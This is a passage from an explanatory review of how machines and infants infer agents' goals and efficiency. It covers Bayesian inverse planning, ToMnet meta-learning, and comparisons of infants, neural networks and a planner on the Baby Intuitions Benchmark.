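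Baker and colleagues built versions of the model that share a planner and a choice rule but make different assumptions about the agent's goals. One allows a single fixed goal, another lets the agent switch goals at any step with some small probability, and a third lets it visit a subgoal before its final goal. When people saw a whole path and then judged what the agent had been aiming for at an earlier point, the goal-switching version had a correlation of 0.95 with their answers, compared with 0.57 for the fixed-goal version. When people watched several paths and then predicted a new one, the subgoal version had a correlation of 0.96. The fixed-goal version scored −0.03, no better than guessing, because it always predicted the most direct route.

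The machine's conclusions therefore depend heavily on which goals the designer allowed it to consider, not just on the assumption that agents are roughly rational. The researchers also fitted β separately in each experiment, and the best values for the winning versions ranged from 0.5 to 5. They suggest that people choose the type of goal that best explains everything observed in a given setting, and show that an ideal learner would have chosen the same types in these experiments. To do the same, the machine would have to infer the type of goal as well as the specific goal.

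In an earlier paper from the same group, *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe applied the idea to infants by giving a simulated observer the detour test. When the agent had curved around an obstacle, the observer assigned a much lower probability to the curved test path than to the straight one. When nothing had been in the way, it assigned the two paths similar probabilities, which matches the results from the infants in the control group.

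For the control group, where the agent curves around nothing, the model inferred that the agent wanted to reach the object *by way of* a particular point on the curve. This explanation does not involve a low β. The path would be odd if the agent wanted only the object. The model's prior gave higher probability to simple goals, so it inferred the more complex goal only when a simple one explained the path badly.

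The paper cites an experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király in which infants seem to reason similarly. A woman switched on a light-box by pressing it with her forehead. A week later, most infants who had seen her do this with her hands free copied the forehead press, as though the method were part of the goal. Most of those who had seen her holding a blanket around herself used their hands instead.

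A noisy agent and an agent with a complicated goal can look the same over one path, but they should behave differently from a new starting point. The noisy agent will wander in a new way, while the other will head for the same intermediate point. In a test by Baker and colleagues, 16 adults saw a mouse run to a piece of cheese from four starting places. When the mouse kept passing through one unmarked spot, even when this meant a detour, people became more confident with each run that it would do so again.

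### How a strong default gives way to evidence

The other explanation, that an agent is inefficient, becomes more useful if the machine can learn β for each agent it observes. The machine starts with a prior over β for agents in general and updates it as it observes a particular agent's actions. The following small example applies the choice rule to whole paths instead of single steps to keep the arithmetic short.

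An agent travels to the same object repeatedly. On each trip it chooses between a direct path with a cost of 4 and a detour with a cost of 8, with probability proportional to exp(−β × cost). The observer's model includes only two kinds of agent, an efficient one with β = 1 and a random one with β = 0, and assigns each a prior probability of 1/2.

An efficient agent takes the detour with probability exp(−8) / (exp(−4) + exp(−8)), or about 0.018, while a random agent takes it half the time. An observer who thinks that half of all agents are random therefore gives the detour a probability of 0.26 before seeing anything, and still considers the direct path almost three times as likely.

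Now suppose the agent takes the direct path eight times. An efficient agent would do this with probability 0.982⁸, or about 0.865, and a random one with probability 0.5⁸, or about 0.004. Dividing the first figure by the sum of the two gives a probability of 0.996 that the agent is efficient. The probability that it will take the detour next time is 0.996 × 0.018 + 0.004 × 0.5, or about 0.02.

If the agent takes the detour eight times instead, the probability that it is efficient falls to about three in a trillion, and the observer gives the detour a probability of 0.5. The table includes some cases in between.

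| What the observer has seen | Probability that β = 1 | Probability of a detour next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| One direct path | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Eight direct paths | 0.996 | 0.02 |
| Eight direct paths, then two detours | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| One detour | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Eight detours | almost 0 | 0.50 |

A detour is stronger evidence than a direct path. A direct path is only about twice as likely from an efficient agent as from a random one, so the observer needs several to become confident that an agent is efficient. A detour is 28 times as likely from the random agent, so a single one almost eliminates the strong expectation of efficiency that the prior gives an observer who has seen nothing else. Two detours undo most of the confidence built up by eight direct paths.

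To compare this with an infant's looking time, one can measure surprise as the negative logarithm of a path's probability, so that less probable paths score higher. After eight direct paths, another direct path scores 0.02 and a detour scores 3.9. After eight detours, both paths score 0.69, so neither should surprise the observer more than the other. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues similarly say in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* that infants form no expectation about an agent that has moved inefficiently from the start.

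But the observer in this example does not match infants perfectly. In Liu and Spelke's third experiment, six-month-olds watched a ball make pointless jumps. After a barrier landed in the ball's path, they still looked longer when it jumped needlessly high. By then, the observer would no longer predict that the ball would move efficiently. It also never assigns a detour a higher probability than a direct path, however many detours it sees, because neither of its two kinds of agent prefers detours. To predict further detours, it would need to consider other goals, such as passing through a point on the detour.

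### A model built for the infants' test

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2022) combines these parts into a model that takes the same kind of test as infants. The model is hierarchical because it uses assumptions about agents in general to learn about each particular agent, then uses what it has learned about that agent to interpret each new trial. Its description of how agents produce behaviour is only nine lines long.

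The model has two unknowns at the level of the agent. One is the agent's preferences among the objects on the screen. The prior for these is a flat Dirichlet distribution, which treats every possible division of preferences among the objects as equally likely. If the objects are a ball and a bear, the model starts by giving each a probability of 1/2 of being chosen. If the agent then goes to the ball eight times out of eight, the probability that it will choose the ball on the next trial rises to 9/10. The probability stays below 1 because an agent with a milder preference might have made the same eight choices.

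These preferences belong to one agent, so when a new agent appears, a model of this kind starts again from the flat prior and does not predict which object the new agent will choose. Gandhi and colleagues wanted this behavior because infants who have learned that one person prefers a toy do not assume that a different person will prefer it too.

The other unknown is the agent's β. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give it an inverse-gamma prior, a standard distribution over positive numbers, but in practice their program uses only five values between 0.2 and 0.8. If the direct-path example had used the same range, the probability of a detour could never have risen above 0.31, whatever the agent did. An observer with this range always expects some efficiency, which is closer to how the infants treated the ball that made pointless jumps. But the designers chose the range, and because it excludes 0, the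 machine could not infer that an agent was completely random, however much evidence it had.

On each trial, the model first removes any goal the agent can't reach, then uses the agent's preferences to determine how likely each remaining goal is. Suppose an agent has always gone to the ball, but solid barriers now surround the ball. A model without the first step would give a low probability to the agent going to the bear, and might infer from that choice that the agent's preferences had changed. With the ball removed, the bear is the only goal left, so the model predicts that the agent will go there, and the choice gives no new evidence about the agent's preferences.

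The model finds routes with A*, a widely used search method that first explores the squares with the lowest sum of the cost to reach them and the estimated cost from there to the goal. It then uses the Boltzmann rule to turn costs into probabilities, and Bayes' rule to infer the agent's preferences and β from the eight familiarisation trials.

The benchmark tests surprise, so the model must convert its probabilities into a rating. The probability of the path is a poor measure on its own, because a long path has many steps, each with a probability below 1, and its overall probability is low even when every step is sensible. An agent can also surprise an observer in different ways, by taking a wasteful route to the object it likes or an efficient route to one it doesn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compute three measures of surprise and rate how plausible an ending is using logistic classifiers,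 which are simple formulas that weight their inputs and return a number between 0 and 1.

### What the designers supplied by hand

The rational-agent prior itself is a small part of such a model. Most of what the designers supplied is something else.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the rules of the grid in PDDL, a language in which a programmer lists the possible actions, what must be true before each one, and what each one changes. A planner depends completely on this list. In some of the benchmark's scenes, a key removes a barrier. A planner can treat fetching the key as a step towards the object only if the list includes what keys do, and an infant watching the scene has no such list.

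They also supplied the contents of each scene. The model reads the state of the scene directly from data files instead of video, so it never has to find the shapes in an image, follow them from frame to frame or work out where a wall ends. Lake and colleagues warned about these hidden computations when they discussed how much work a simple-sounding bias can require.

The designers also used some training data. They tuned the classifiers on 220 synthetic episodes and adjusted one by hand. This tuning concerns how to report surprise, and the theory of agents doesn't depend on it, but it means the built-in assumptions did not produce the benchmark answers entirely on their own. The logistic formula and the weights printed in the paper disagree in sign, so anyone rebuilding the classifiers from the text would have to reverse one of them.

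Baker and colleagues acknowledged giving their own models similar help, namely the agent's cost function and the fact that its moves have their intended effects. They argued that people plausibly bring the same background knowledge to the task, but said researchers should test this. They also left open what form the knowledge takes in people. An observer might have a theory that agents are rational, or she might use her own planning ability to simulate what she would do in the agent's place. If she simulates, nobody would need to build in a separate assumption about other agents, because her own planning would already supply one.

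The assumption that the agent sees the whole map is harder to defend outside a simple maze. If someone takes the long way round because she doesn't know that a wall is gone, the model would infer that she is acting noisily or enjoys the walk. The remedy is to infer beliefs and goals together, which Baker and colleagues sketched but did not build. This is much harder, because perfect planning under uncertainty is computationally intractable and the machine has to approximate it. According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, later inverse planning models can closely match the way people infer beliefs, costs and habits from behaviour.

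However, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* that every probabilistic model so far describes a particular agent doing a particular task, such as a student choosing between food trucks. A model of someone in a maze includes the fact that walls are solid, and a model of someone playing noughts and crosses includes the rules of the game, but neither is part of a theory of mind. They compare this to physics, where no single circuit diagram is the theory of electromagnetism. They propose treating a theory of mind as a programming language, with words such as "knows" and "wants", in which one can write a model for each new situation. They use a language called memo, which several laboratories already use to build such models.

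A language of this kind separates the general assumptions about agents from the facts about each situation, but in existing models a researcher usually still has to provide the facts and write the program. The researcher often also decides in advance which goals and beliefs the machine can consider. This is easy for a screen with two objects but much harder for an ordinary kitchen. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses a language model to propose the possibilities instead.

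## How could the same expectation be learned from data?

The designer of an inverse planner writes down how goals lead to actions. A neural network could instead learn to predict actions by observing many different agents, without being told that agents have goals. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built the best-known network of this kind, ToMnet, to predict an unfamiliar agent's behaviour after a few observations. One of the team was Matthew Botvinick, whose commentary on Lake and colleagues had called for machines that construct their own models.

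Their method was meta-learning, or learning to learn. In ordinary training, a network might practise predicting one agent until it can predict that agent well. In meta-learning, it practises on many agents and gets better at learning about the next one.

### The three parts of ToMnet

ToMnet observes agents in mazes on an 11-by-11 grid, with randomly placed walls and four coloured objects. Each run through a maze is an episode.

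The first part, the character net, takes recordings of an agent's past episodes, turns each into a short list of numbers, and adds the lists together. The total summarizes what the agent is like. The second part, the mental state net, does something similar for the current episode so far. The third, the prediction net, combines both summaries with the current state of the maze and gives a probability for each of the agent's five possible actions (moving in one of four directions or staying put). In most of the experiments, it also predicts which object the agent will take and which squares the agent will visit.

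Nobody specifies what the summaries should contain. Training compares each prediction with what the agent did and computes a loss. For actions, this loss is the same logarithmic measure of surprise as in the detour example. Training then adjusts all three parts together to reduce the loss. If recording an agent's favourite object improves predictions, training will tend to produce summaries that record it.

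After training, the network's internal settings (its weights) stay fixed, and only the summaries change from agent to agent. Rabinowitz and colleagues call the weights a general theory of mind and the summaries an agent-specific one. In Bayesian terms, the weights act as a prior over agents, and each summary acts as the observer's conclusions about one agent.

### Preferences in a grid world

The first agents in the ToMnet experiments had no goals, and each chose among the five actions with fixed probabilities. In one population, nearly every agent almost always repeated a single action, while agents in another spread their choices more evenly. An ideal observer who sees an agent step left once should give another left step a probability of 0.96 in the first population and 0.25 in the second. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a separate network on each population, and the networks' predictions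 came close to the ideal ones. A network trained on one population did worse on agents from another. Meta-learning therefore produces whatever prior suits the agents in the training data, without favouring a rational-agent prior.

The next agents did have goals. Each received a reward for reaching an object and a small penalty for every step, and each strongly preferred one of the four objects. With no past observations of an agent, ToMnet predicted that the agent would move out of corners and, if it could reach only one object, would take that one. After seeing some of the agent's past behaviour, the network predicted that the agent would head for its preferred object in a new maze. The wall test requires the same kind of generalisation, from behaviour in one layout to behaviour in another.

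In another version, the penalty for each step was 50 times higher for a fifth of the agents, so they generally took whichever object was closest. One past episode was often enough for ToMnet to distinguish the two kinds of agent. If an agent had gone out of its way for an object, the network predicted that it would seek the same object from any starting position. If it had taken the nearest object, the network mostly predicted that it would take the nearest one again. Ten-month-olds similarly use an agent's effort to judge how much it values a goal.

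However, all of these agents computed their best routes with a planning algorithm. The researchers left the rational model of choice out of the observer but used it to generate the observer's training data. The experiment shows that a network can recover such a model from behaviour, but it doesn't show that a network trained on records of real people or animals would learn the same expectation.

Rabinowitz and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing the planners with neural networks trained by trial and error to collect rewards. Some of these agents were blind, some could see a small area but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet trained on 120 of them and then predicted the behaviour of 120 others. Its reported loss corresponds to a typical probability of 0.48 for the action a new agent took, compared with 0.33 for a version without either summary. When the researchers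 gave it the character summary of the wrong agent, the probability fell to 0.18, slightly below the 0.2 expected from guessing among five actions, so the network was evidently using what it had recorded about each agent.

It also found a distinction that the researchers had not known about. When they limited how much information the summaries could carry, the agents with sight but no memory fell into two groups, one that explored by following walls on the left and one that followed walls on the right. A designer who listed the kinds of agent in advance would have had to think of this distinction.

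### False beliefs

To predict someone who is mistaken, an observer has to separate what that person knows from what is true. The classic test is the Sally-Anne task. Sally leaves an object in one place, someone moves it while she is away, and the observer has to say where she thinks it is.

In ToMnet's version, agents could see only a five-by-five area around them and had to visit a marked square before collecting their preferred object. When an agent reached the square, there was a one-in-ten chance that the four objects would swap places. ToMnet's input showed the whole maze, but the agent would notice the swap only if it happened nearby. After a swap out of sight, agents kept heading for where they had last seen the object, as ToMnet predicted. However, the network didn't learn exactly how far agents could see, and it overestimated the effect of distant swaps.

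The results were much the same when ToMnet's training data included no swaps, so it can't simply have memorised how agents respond to them. Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded that an understanding of false beliefs can arise from observing competent agents with limited information. But a simpler rule might explain part of the result. A network that had learned only that nearby things influence agents more than distant ones would also predict that a distant swap has little effect on the next step, and its predictions would change gradually with distance, as ToMnet's did.

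Later researchers, including Gelpí and colleagues, have worried about such shortcuts. A 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* reports that a variant called ToMnet-N also predicted agents' paths accurately. The paper attributes this mainly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which were false-belief scenarios. That explanation is plausible for the variant but less convincing for the original network, which did about as well without having seen any swaps.

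### Why predicting many agents produces a prior

There is a mathematical reason to expect results like ToMnet's with random agents. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, considered a learner that observes sequences from many sources without being told which source produced each one. If the learner minimises its average loss, its predictions are

π*(τ) = Σ P(θ) P(τ|θ)

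Here τ is a sequence of behaviour, θ is a type of agent, P(θ) is the share of that type in the training data, and P(τ|θ) is the probability that an agent of that type behaves in that way. The sum, which runs over all types, is also what a Bayesian observer would predict if its prior for each type were P(θ). The mix of agents in the training data therefore replaces the prior a designer would have written down.

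The two kinds of agent from the earlier detour example show why. An efficient agent takes the detour with probability 0.018, and a random agent takes it half the time. Suppose the training data contain 900 efficient agents and 100 random ones, and each agent makes two trips. On the first trip, about 16 efficient agents and 50 random ones take the detour, or 66 out of 1,000. A network that gives the detour a probability of 0.066 has an average loss of 0.24. If it gave the detour a probability of only 0.01, its loss would rise to 0.31, because each detour that occurred would add more to the loss. At 0.5, the loss would be 0.69.

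The network then has to predict the second trip for the 66 agents that took the detour. Of the 50 random ones, 25 will take it again, but almost none of the 16 efficient ones will. About 38% of the group therefore repeats the detour, so predicting 0.38 gives the lowest loss. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for an observer with a prior of 0.9 that an agent is efficient. The network only has to match how often each history in the training data leads to each outcome, without having to apply the rule or label any agent as efficient.

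The following table gives the ideal learner's probability of a detour on the next trip for three different training mixes.

| Efficient agents in training | Nothing seen yet | After one direct path | After one detour | After eight direct paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.02 |

The mix of agents in the training data matters most when the learner has observed little of an agent's behavior. After observing an agent take eight direct paths, even a learner trained mostly on random agents assigns a high probability to that agent being efficient.

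Ortega and colleagues also looked inside a small network they had trained to predict tosses of coins with unknown biases. Its memory states formed a pattern closely resembling a count of heads and tails, which is all the information an ideal predictor needs. A follow-up paper, *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020), found that trained networks and ideal Bayesian learners behaved alike on several prediction and gambling tasks, and that each could approximately simulate the other's internal computation. These tasks are far simpler than predicting people, but the results show that the theory can describe real networks.

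### Where the argument stops

The result applies to a learner that has found the best possible solution, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". The network must be able to represent that solution, have enough memory for the relevant history, and reach it through training. None of this is certain for a complicated population of agents.

Even a perfect learner can infer only the types of agent in its training mix. Suppose it has seen efficient and random agents, and then meets one that always takes the detour because it enjoys the view. An ideal learner's prior for that type is zero, so after eight detours it would wrongly conclude that the agent is random, just as the hand-built observer with the same two types would. A real network might do better or worse, because the theory doesn't cover histories that never occurred in training, and the network's response to them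 depends on how it generalises.

New layouts raise the same problem. If every maze in training has a wall between the agent and the object, minimising the loss cannot favour "agents take the shortest open route" over "agents curve". ToMnet's training mazes avoided this problem because their walls were placed at random, so a rule tied to one layout would fail in the next. A network that passed the wall test after such training would have succeeded partly because the mazes varied.

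This makes the contrast with built-in priors less sharp. A researcher who generates 900 efficient agents and 100 random ones has chosen a prior of 0.9, just like one who writes that number into a program. Ortega and colleagues say that meta-learning depends crucially on skilful design of the training tasks, and they knew of no adequate formal language to describe how the tasks shape what a network learns. They add that meta-learning can also happen without a designer, when a learner with limited memory observes one long stream of data. That is closer to an infant's situation, but it makes what the learner acquires hard to control.

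### Predicting well without representing goals

Ortega and colleagues write only that trained networks behave *as if* they had a probabilistic model. A network can match a planner's predictions on every maze similar to those in training without containing anything that corresponds to a goal or a cost. Different training runs on the same data can also produce different internal rules.

One way to tell whether a network reasons like a planner is to change something that a planner treats separately. Suppose part of the floor becomes muddy and slow to cross. An inverse planner needs only one new number, the effort of crossing a muddy square, to recompute every route. A network that represents effort might adapt after seeing one agent avoid the mud, while a network that has learned the typical shapes of paths would need many new examples. In the simpler experiments, ToMnet's summaries of agents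 were clearly grouped by the agents' preferred objects, so they contained information about preferences. This doesn't establish that the network combined preferences with effort as a planner does.

A network can make accurate predictions without representing the laws that govern what it predicts. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a network that predicted the paths of planets very accurately. The researchers then tested how it extrapolated from a small amount of new information. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have favoured answers based on gravitational force, but the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law.

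In a similar setting, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that a small design choice could change what a network learned. A network given a long stretch of an orbit learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When the researchers limited it to the two most recent positions, it learned a Newtonian model instead, because two positions give a planet's velocity but are too few to fit a curve. The network was given no information about gravity. By analogy, a network trained on agents might learn the shapes of paths or the reasons for them, depending on generic features of its design, although neither paper tested agents.

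### Recent models trained on trajectories

Several current systems build on ToMnet. *ToMCAT* (2025) uses the same three parts to predict the behaviour of teammates. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a network that estimates what a partner in the cooking game Overcooked intends to do, such as pick up an onion. The researchers list the possible intentions in advance, and the network learns them from labels the game supplies.

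Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, tried to make a network represent desires and beliefs explicitly. They simulated pedestrians walking to one of 24 places. Each pedestrian had preferences among the places and might wrongly believe that some were closed. The network estimated these preferences and beliefs from earlier walks, then used the estimates and the current path to predict the destination. The simulator supplied the true preferences and beliefs during training.

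The researchers compared the network with an inverse planner that used the Boltzmann rule and data on how often each pedestrian had visited each place. Halfway through a walk, the network identified the destination 36% of the time and the planner 35%. For pedestrians who were not in the training data, the planner was right 40% of the time and the network 36%. At the end of the walk, the planner reached 93% for pedestrians in the training data and the network only 56%. The test favoured the planner because the simulated pedestrians took nearly the shortest paths, which matched its assumptions. The network also averaged over the whole path, which diluted the evidence from the last step.

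The explicit estimates are useful because researchers can edit them. When Doering and colleagues changed a pedestrian's preferences to favour food, the predicted destinations shifted towards places that serve it. When they edited the beliefs so that the pedestrian thought the likely destination was closed, its probability fell. But the network was poor at detecting mistaken beliefs, scoring 33% on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, where 100% is perfect. A version with no belief component performed within one percentage point of the full network at predicting destinations. In this setting, then, representing beliefs did little to improve destination predictions, and the network learned to do it mainly because it was trained to match belief labels.

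Nobody has such labels for real people. Rabinowitz and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a version of ToMnet to report agents' beliefs, and suggested that people might get round it because they have access to some of their own mental states. *MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach, in which each agent learns to infer goals and beliefs from its own past behaviour, then applies what it has learned to other agents. This resembles the theory that infants learn about reaching from their own reaches.

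In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) doubt that observers need to infer goals so often. People frequently follow scripts, such as "wait for the green light, then go", and an observer can predict them without knowing where they are headed. Their system uses a language model to write short programs that could have produced the observed behaviour, then weighs the programs using Bayes' rule. They say existing learned models are brittle and need a lot of data, and report that their system was up to 50% more accurate than the alternatives, including networks trained to imitate recorded actions. If they are right about scripts, a learner trained on enough human behaviour should acquire many expectations that have little to do with efficiency, such as expecting someone to wait for the light at an empty crossing when it would be quicker to walk.

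### The bitter lesson and the infant's data

Sutton (2019) makes the general case for learning over hand-built knowledge in *The Bitter Lesson*. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it keep improving. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but later stops helping and can get in the way. In chess, for example, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Search or learning also overtook methods based on human expertise in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general methods for discovering structure, and he lists "multiple agents" among the things they should not build in.

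Sutton's argument applies only partly to inverse planning, because planning is a form of search, one of the two methods he recommends. His objection applies to what the designer adds, such as the list of possible goals and the penalty for each step. He also notes that modern vision networks keep a few built-in assumptions, such as convolution, which provides the translational invariance that Botvinick and colleagues accepted. An expectation that agents act efficiently is more specific than convolution, but much simpler than the expert chess knowledge he criticises.

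His evidence is also historical, and comes from fields where researchers could easily measure success and get as much data or computation as they needed. It gives a reason to bet on learning in the long run, but it doesn't explain how infants manage with so little data. For its main experiments, ToMnet trained on 32 million examples, in two million batches of 16. Even the network that learned to predict coin tosses needed 100,000 sequences of ten tosses, although a designer could write the rule as a one-line formula. Six-month-olds have watched only a few people closely, yet they expect a cartoon ball to move efficiently. The comparison is rough, since infants receive months of rich visual experience, while ToMnet received tidy grids with every object already identified. Still, nothing in ToMnet's results suggests that a general network could learn the expectation from as few agents as an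 infant has seen.

A defender of learning can reply that ToMnet needs millions of examples only for its initial training, after which it can learn about a new agent from a single episode. Evolution might have done the equivalent of that initial training for infants. This would explain how infants learn from so little, but it would also mean that they are born with the expectation, as core-knowledge theorists claim. If infants instead do the initial training in their first months, they must learn much more efficiently than ToMnet.

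## How do infants, trained networks and built-in planners compare on the same tests?

Gandhi and colleagues designed the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB) to test infants and machines on the same tasks. Infants, trained networks and a built-in planner have all taken it. The networks easily learned to expect agents to take efficient paths, although nobody had built in that expectation. They had far more trouble working out which object an agent wanted and whether a preference belonged to one agent or to all of them. The planner did well on nearly every task, including some on which infants showed no reliable expectation.

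### Six tasks with the same shapes

BIB's agents are coloured shapes without eyes or limbs that move around a grid viewed from above. Each test consists of eight familiarisation trials followed by one of two endings. As in the wall test, the unexpected ending looks more like the familiarisation trials than the expected one does, but the agent's behaviour makes less sense. A machine gets a pair of endings right if it gives the unexpected one a higher surprise score, so guessing would score 50%.

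Two of the six tasks repeat classic infant experiments. The object-goal task is a version of Woodward's test, in which two objects swap places after the agent has gone to the same one eight times. The efficient-agent task is the wall test, except that the barrier sometimes moves instead of disappearing.

The other four tasks add a complication:

- In the multi-agent task, one agent always chooses the same object. Then either that agent or a newcomer goes to the other object, which should be more surprising when the first agent does it.
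- In the inaccessible-goal task, an agent abandons its usual object for the other one, either because barriers now surround the first or for no visible reason.
- In the inefficient-agent task, an agent takes curved paths with nothing in its way, and the question is what the observer expects of it when the layout changes.
- In the instrumental-action task, an agent fetches a key to remove a green barrier around an object. Later the barrier no longer blocks the object, and the agent goes either straight to the object or, pointlessly, to the key.

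Machines also get 28,000 training episodes. In 10,000, an agent moves to a single object, going around barriers where necessary. In another 10,000, an agent repeatedly chooses between two objects right beside it. A further 4,000 show one agent replacing another, and the last 4,000 show an agent using a key to get out of an enclosure. Every episode ends as expected, so none shows an agent wasting effort or changing its preference.

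The tests require a network to combine what it has learned from different episodes. To pass the object-goal task, for example, it must combine what it learned about how agents travel with the fact that agents have favourite objects, which it learned from episodes where the agent stands next to the objects. Gandhi and colleagues included the training episodes as a generous substitute for the few minutes in which infants get used to the display. They also allow machines to have extra pretraining and built-in knowledge.

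### How 11-month-olds responded

Stojnić and colleagues tested infants over Zoom. An experimenter who could not tell which video was playing recorded when each infant looked at the screen, and caretakers kept their eyes closed. In the first experiment, 26 infants took one or both of the classic tasks. They looked longer when the agent went to the new object (p = 0.040) and when it took a path that was no longer efficient (p = 0.016). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if infants in general had no preference between the endings, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The paper reports an F statistic of 2.60 for the efficiency result, which would give a p-value of about 0.12. A t statistic of 2.60 would give the reported 0.016, so the F is probably a mislabelled t.

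In the preregistered second experiment, 58 infants took at least one of the six tasks and 32 took all six. Each task had 47 to 49 infants.

| Task | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Object goal | 0.049 | Longer looks when the agent chose the new object |
| Efficient agent | 0.008 | Longer looks at the inefficient path |
| Inefficient agent | 0.119 | No reliable difference |
| Multi-agent | 0.071 | No reliable difference, with longer looks at the "expected" ending |
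| Inaccessible goal | 0.891 | No reliable difference |
| Instrumental action | 0.853 | No reliable difference |

The object-goal result only just reaches significance, and with six tests, one result near 0.05 could easily arise by chance. Across all six tasks, infants did not look reliably longer at the unexpected endings (p = 0.133). But both successes repeat findings from the first experiment and agree with many earlier studies, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

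In the efficiency test, infants expected the agent to head efficiently for the object even though barriers stood between them. Infants of this age take into account what an agent can see, so they apparently treated the barriers as blocking the agent's movement but not its view. Baker and colleagues' planners make the same assumption.

Stojnić and colleagues suggest that features of the videos caused some of the failures. In the multi-agent task, the new agent appeared only in the "expected" ending, and infants may have looked at it longer because it was new. Earlier experiments that found agent-specific expectations had shown the new agent in both endings. In the inaccessible-goal task, the arrangement of barriers changed before the test, which may have made the scene look like a different place where the agent's old preference need not apply. Infants also had no way of knowing what the key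 did, whereas in earlier experiments on tools they either already knew the tool, such as a cloth that brings a toy closer when pulled, or got to handle it first.

These explanations are plausible, since infants have passed related tests in other studies. Gandhi and colleagues cite one in which 12-month-olds understood pulling a cloth as a means of getting a toy. But Stojnić and colleagues proposed the explanations after seeing the results, and testing them would require new videos.

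### Do infants expect efficiency from an inefficient agent?

Stojnić and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion from the inefficient-agent task that infants expect even previously inefficient agents to act efficiently in a new environment. They also conclude that the networks they tested lack this default. If infants do have it, that would be good evidence for a rational-agent prior that a few observations can't overturn.

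The researchers infer that infants treated the two agents alike from two results that were not significant. Infants did not look reliably longer when the inefficient agent continued to move inefficiently (p = 0.119), and a direct comparison with the efficient-agent task found no reliable difference (p = 0.484). But the experiment was too small to reliably detect a difference, so finding none is weak evidence that the two effects are similar. Suppose infants had no expectation about the inefficient agent, so that the tasks differed by the full effect found in the efficient-agent task. If the measurements were about equally noisy in both tasks, the direct comparison would still have given a p-value of only about 0.05.

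The small difference could therefore mean that all infants weakly expected efficiency, that some strongly expected it, or that none did and the difference is noise. Elsewhere in the paper, Stojnić and colleagues more cautiously suggest that the new layout may have triggered the default only weakly or only in some infants. The best evidence for the default is still Liu and Spelke's experiment with the ball that made pointless jumps. Unlike the earlier control groups, that experiment introduced a new obstacle. An experiment with many more infants that varied only the kind of change could test whether a new obstacle matters.

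This uncertainty also affects the machines' scores, because the benchmark's correct answers for inefficient agents came from the older control groups. In the machine version of the task, a previously efficient agent and a previously inefficient agent both take a wasteful path, and the machine passes if it is more surprised by the efficient agent's path than by the inefficient agent's. Gandhi and colleagues therefore criticised their networks for expecting efficiency from agents that had been inefficient. Two years later, Stojnić and colleagues compared efficient and inefficient endings for an inefficient agent, and criticised very similar networks for not expecting efficiency from it. An observer could satisfy both standards by expecting some efficiency from every agent and more from agents that have been efficient before, but the infant data are too imprecise to show whether infants do this.

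### The scores

Gandhi and colleagues based their first three networks on ToMnet. Two of them, an MLP (multilayer perceptron) and an RNN (recurrent neural network), predict the agent's next move. The MLP processes each moment of the earlier trials separately, while the RNN processes the moments in order. The third network predicts the next frame of the video. Each network's surprise is its largest prediction error at any point in the ending.

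Three later networks use transformers, an architecture that learns which parts of its input to relate to one another. Hein and Diepold (2022), in *Winning Solution of the BIB MVCS Challenge 2022*, trained one to predict the agent's next position and the next frame. Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that tested 230 multimodal models for core knowledge, trained another on frames alone in *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*. They used BIB's training episodes and additional ones of their own. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, built the third, IRENE, which combines a transformer with a graph network. IRENE receives each scene as a list instead of as video. The list gives the type, position, colour and shape of each thing in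 the scene, and the spatial relations between them.

The planner is the hierarchical Bayesian model from *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each system got right. The first three rows cover the two tasks that infants succeeded on.

| Test | MLP | RNN | Video RNN | Transformer (2022) | Transformer (2024) | IRENE | Planner |
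|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object goal | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 80.8 | 73.7 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| Efficient agent, path control | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 98.1 | 94.9 |
| Efficient agent, time control | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
| Inefficient agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 34.1 | 80.4 | 85.7 | 96.6 |
| Multi-agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 50.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
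| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 85.5 | 78.9 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Key, no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 78.4 | 98.8 |
| Key, irrelevant barrier | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 91.9 | 57.3 | 52.4 | 97.0 |
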